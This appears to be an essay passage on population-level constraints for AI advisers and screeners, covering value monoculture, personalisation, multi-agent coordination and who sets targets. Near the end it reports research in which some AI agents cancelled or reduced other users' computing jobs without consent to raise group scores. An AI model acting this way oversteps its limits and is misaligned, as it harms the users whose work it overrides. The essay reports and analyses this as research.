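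A population-level constraint would not fit easily among Claude's seven "hard constraints", which forbid actions such as helping to create weapons that could cause mass casualties. Askell and colleagues designed these so that Claude can always obey all of them by refusing to act. Refusing wouldn't guarantee that a population-level constraint is met. For example, if every copy of a screening model declined to recommend anyone, this would break a limit on how many applicants are rejected everywhere.

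### When models give everyone the same kind of answer

Crowding harms people who want the same thing, but a model can also fail people who want different things by giving them all the same kind of answer. To measure this, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose the best of four responses to each. The researchers had written or selected three of the four to reflect different values. For someone struggling with a loss, for example, one response might appeal to religious faith and another might say that healing takes time.

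The main analysis used two dimensions from international research on values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from valuing economic and physical security to valuing self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, almost all their responses were on the secular and self-expressive side. By the researchers' measure, the models' range covered only 41% of people's preferences.

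The people may differ somewhat less than this suggests, because some of the spread among them is likely to be chance. About 70% of the requests concerned these two dimensions, so a participant's position on each would rest on about seven choices, whereas the researchers averaged each model's position over all the relevant requests. The models were also less uniform in other languages, and in Hindi some of them moved towards traditional values.

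This sameness affects training because people can only express a preference for responses they are shown. When Zhang and colleagues drew four responses from a model in the usual way, only 15% of sets, on average, included one that reflected traditional values. The figure rose to 60% when they asked the model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. Using it with one model was much better for teaching models to follow varied preferences than ordinary sampling from 21 models.

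They used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the five countries. The requirement that the four responses differ is a small population-level constraint, because it applies to the set and not to any one response. But it applies only to data collection, so a developer could still train a model on the average of all these preferences and end up with one kind of answer for everybody.

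### Would personalised models solve the problem?

Gârbacea argues that developers should stop averaging raters' preferences. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, a model trained on the average will learn to be direct with everyone. A model that learned what each person wanted could satisfy both groups. Gârbacea calls this a Pareto improvement, meaning it makes some people better off and nobody worse off.

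That is plausible for tone, length or technical detail, because giving one person a longer answer takes nothing away from anyone else. It isn't true of jobs. All 1,000 people in the career example would rather be electricians, so even a perfectly personalised model would send them all to the same course. Personalisation makes r fit each user better, but the score is still an average over separate responses.

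Personalisation also has combined effects across a population. Gârbacea acknowledges the risks of manipulation and of filter bubbles, in which people mostly encounter what they already agree with. The proposed answer is "bounded" personalisation, which adapts to individuals only within safety limits that apply to everyone.

In hiring, the user is normally the employer. Models that adapted to each employer's priorities might reject different people, which could help someone like Maya. But she could still receive ten rejections if all ten employers wanted similar things, or if the models learned each employer's priorities from its existing staff and those staff were similar across employers.

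### One agent for everyone, or one each?

If separate decisions can produce a bad outcome together, it may help to let one model see all of them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 scenarios where several people needed the same limited resource. In one version, a single agent (the coordinator) served everyone. In another, each person had their own agent, and the agents could message each other.

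The table shows results for two models in three of the four settings. For the computing budget and the code queue, the figures are percentages of the best achievable result. For the clinic, they show how often the clinic both gave an urgent patient an appointment in time and rebooked the patient who had to move.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
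|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for adding code to a project | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator was about twice as likely to honour a particular person's request, such as ordering only a side dish.

In the career example, each piece of advice looked good on its own, but in these failures many of the agents served their own users badly. When the number of researchers sharing a budget rose from four to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. At the clinic, agents often put urgent patients on a waiting list or booked them for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Paliskara and colleagues show that giving everyone a capable agent can produce a poor result for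 the group, but they don't show that this happens when the agents serve their users well.

Better instructions often closed the gap. When the researchers told the clinic's agents to act on information from other callers, to book before ending the call and not to offer urgent patients alternatives to a same-day visit, Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's. For group orders, they made the software block payment until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then succeeded in 73% of the cases it had previously failed, compared with 46% when it tried again without the block. Neither remedy changed the model's values, but both require somebody to be in charge of the shared system. Because some shared systems have nobody in charge, the researchers also suggest training agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users.

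### Can a model follow a constraint it cannot see?

A model that answers one person usually doesn't know what it has told anyone else. The essay *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* points out that copies of a model have separate contexts and no shared memory, and that many of them handle a small task without knowing how it fits into a larger one. A model therefore knows much less than a human employee does about how others use its work.

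A model can still follow some constraints. The career adviser could recommend the electrician's course to each person with a probability of 0.6, without keeping count. The total would usually be within about 15 of the intended 600, and on average only about six people would end up without work. But choosing that probability requires knowing that roughly 1,000 people are asking and that there are 600 openings, and a single conversation is unlikely to reveal this.

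A hidden lottery would also be dishonest if the model told 400 people that plumbing was their best option, and Askell and colleagues want Claude never to create false impressions. The model could instead tell everyone that electricians earn more but that the course may be crowded. If people responded sensibly, 750 would train as electricians and 80% of them would find work, so the course would be worth 8 on average, the same as plumbing. The average across everyone would then be 8, better than the 6 when everyone follows the original advice but worse than the 9.2 with the cap.

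People may not respond so neatly. When Ezaki and colleagues told Claude Haiku 5.5 agents how many others were competing, the agents still all chose the same server.

### What if other developers do nothing?

Suppose a rival model sends another 1,000 people in the same region to the electrician's course. The careful model's 600 trainee electricians compete with them for 600 jobs, so each has a 37.5% chance of getting one. The careful model's users get 5.5 on average, which is still better than the 3 they would get if it also sent everyone to that course. A developer can therefore help its users even if its competitors do nothing.

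But the cap is now wrong. If the careful model sent only 400 people to the electrician's course and 600 to the plumber's, its users would average 6.5. To set the right cap, its developer needs to know what other models are advising, and has to change the cap whenever that advice changes.

### Who has the authority to choose the target?

Real constraints involve more disagreement than the career example, where everyone agrees on what the jobs are worth. A developer would have to decide how much accuracy employers should give up to limit systemic rejection, or which groups to compare when limiting gaps between groups.

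There is evidence that models already take positions that many people don't share. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4's answers to 55 questions from an international values survey with those of people in 90 countries. Claude's answers were closest to those of people in Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, and on most questions they were more extreme than any country's average. When users asking for advice mentioned which of 12 countries they lived in, Claude adjusted its tone but not its position. Pourdavood chose the questions because countries disagree about them, so the results don't apply to less divisive subjects, and the model is older than the January 2026 constitution.

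Different models also seem to divide resources in similar ways. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked four models from different companies to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany. On average, the models gave pensions about 15% of the money, while the researchers put the real share at 40% to 45%. The models gave housing about four times its real share. The higher housing share isn't necessarily a mistake, since the question mentioned both countries' housing shortages. But voters in neither country chose these priorities, and a developer that trained its own priorities into a widely used model would also bypass voters.

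One response is to consult the public. Pourdavood cites an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans helped write a set of principles for a model. The model trained on these principles showed less bias on some measures than one trained on principles written by researchers. However, the experiment didn't consult anyone outside the United States.

Publishing the target is another partial answer. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI's discussion of its public description of how its models should behave, argues that this clarity helps people question how AI treats them and raise concerns about fairness. That works best for treatment a person can observe. Maya knows when an employer rejects her, but not how many other people were rejected by all ten employers. For a population-level constraint, a developer would also have to publish measurements of the pattern.

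### Is it fair to the person who gets the worse answer?

The cap sends 400 people to a course worth 8, although any one of them could expect almost 10 by ignoring the advice. They might object that they asked for help with their own careers, not with the region's labour market. Like the college quota that treated equally able applicants differently, the cap gives some people a worse result to improve a total.

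This complaint has a good reply if the model chooses the 400 at random. Before the draw, each user can expect 9.2 under the cap and 6 without it, so each has reason to prefer the cap. But this reply depends on the users being alike, because a constraint that improved one group's results by worsening another's would not give the second group the same reason to accept it.

Pursuing a good result for the group can also lead a model to override individuals. In the shared computing budget, agents using GPT and Qwen models cancelled or reduced other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Paliskara and colleagues found that runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. If a developer rewarded a model only for the group's result, the model might learn to interfere more often. A population-level constraint would therefore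 also need limits on what a model may do to any one person.

### Where should the constraint apply?

A developer could write a population-level constraint into the model's values, apply it when testing the model, or leave it to the organisations that use the model and their regulators.

The model's values seem better suited to general habits than to numerical limits, because the model would have to guess the numbers needed to apply a limit. For example, a model could mention that a popular option may be crowded, and avoid steering everyone to the same choice when several are about equally good. It could also be more cautious about rejecting a job applicant on weak evidence if other employers are likely to use the same model.

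Developers are better placed to detect patterns across a population. Askell and colleagues note that Anthropic can see patterns across many interactions that individual conversations may not reveal, and can use what it learns to give Claude more specific guidelines. For example, Anthropic's research on the values Claude expresses found that the model leans most towards warmth in Arabic and Hindi, and most towards rigour in English and Russian.

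A developer could test for systemic rejection in much the same way. It could have a new model screen the same invented applicants for many employers with different instructions, then compare the share rejected by every employer with the independence baseline. It could also include rival models, which it can use but not change. This would show whether the new model gives applicants another real chance or mostly repeats the rejections they already get. The developer still wouldn't know how many jobs there are or what employers do with the model's recommendations.

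The organisation that deploys a model may have information about the whole population. A job centre that offered the model as a career adviser could tell it, in each conversation, how many places remained on each course. The job centre would then have to decide whether to allocate places by lottery or to whoever asks first. In hiring, a vendor's records can show systemic rejection, and a regulator has more authority than a private company to decide how much of it is acceptable.

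This division of work resembles Rawls's view that institutions should maintain background conditions so that individuals can pursue their own aims. A model could focus on the person it is helping, provided that someone else monitored the pattern across the population. Askell and colleagues take a similar approach to misuse. They say Claude need not act as the last line of defence because Anthropic and its business customers have their own safeguards.

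The arrangement is weakest when people consult a chatbot directly. If 1,000 people ask it about courses, no job centre or vendor is involved, and a regulator is unlikely to see the conversations. The developer may be the only one able to notice that its model is sending all of them to the same place.
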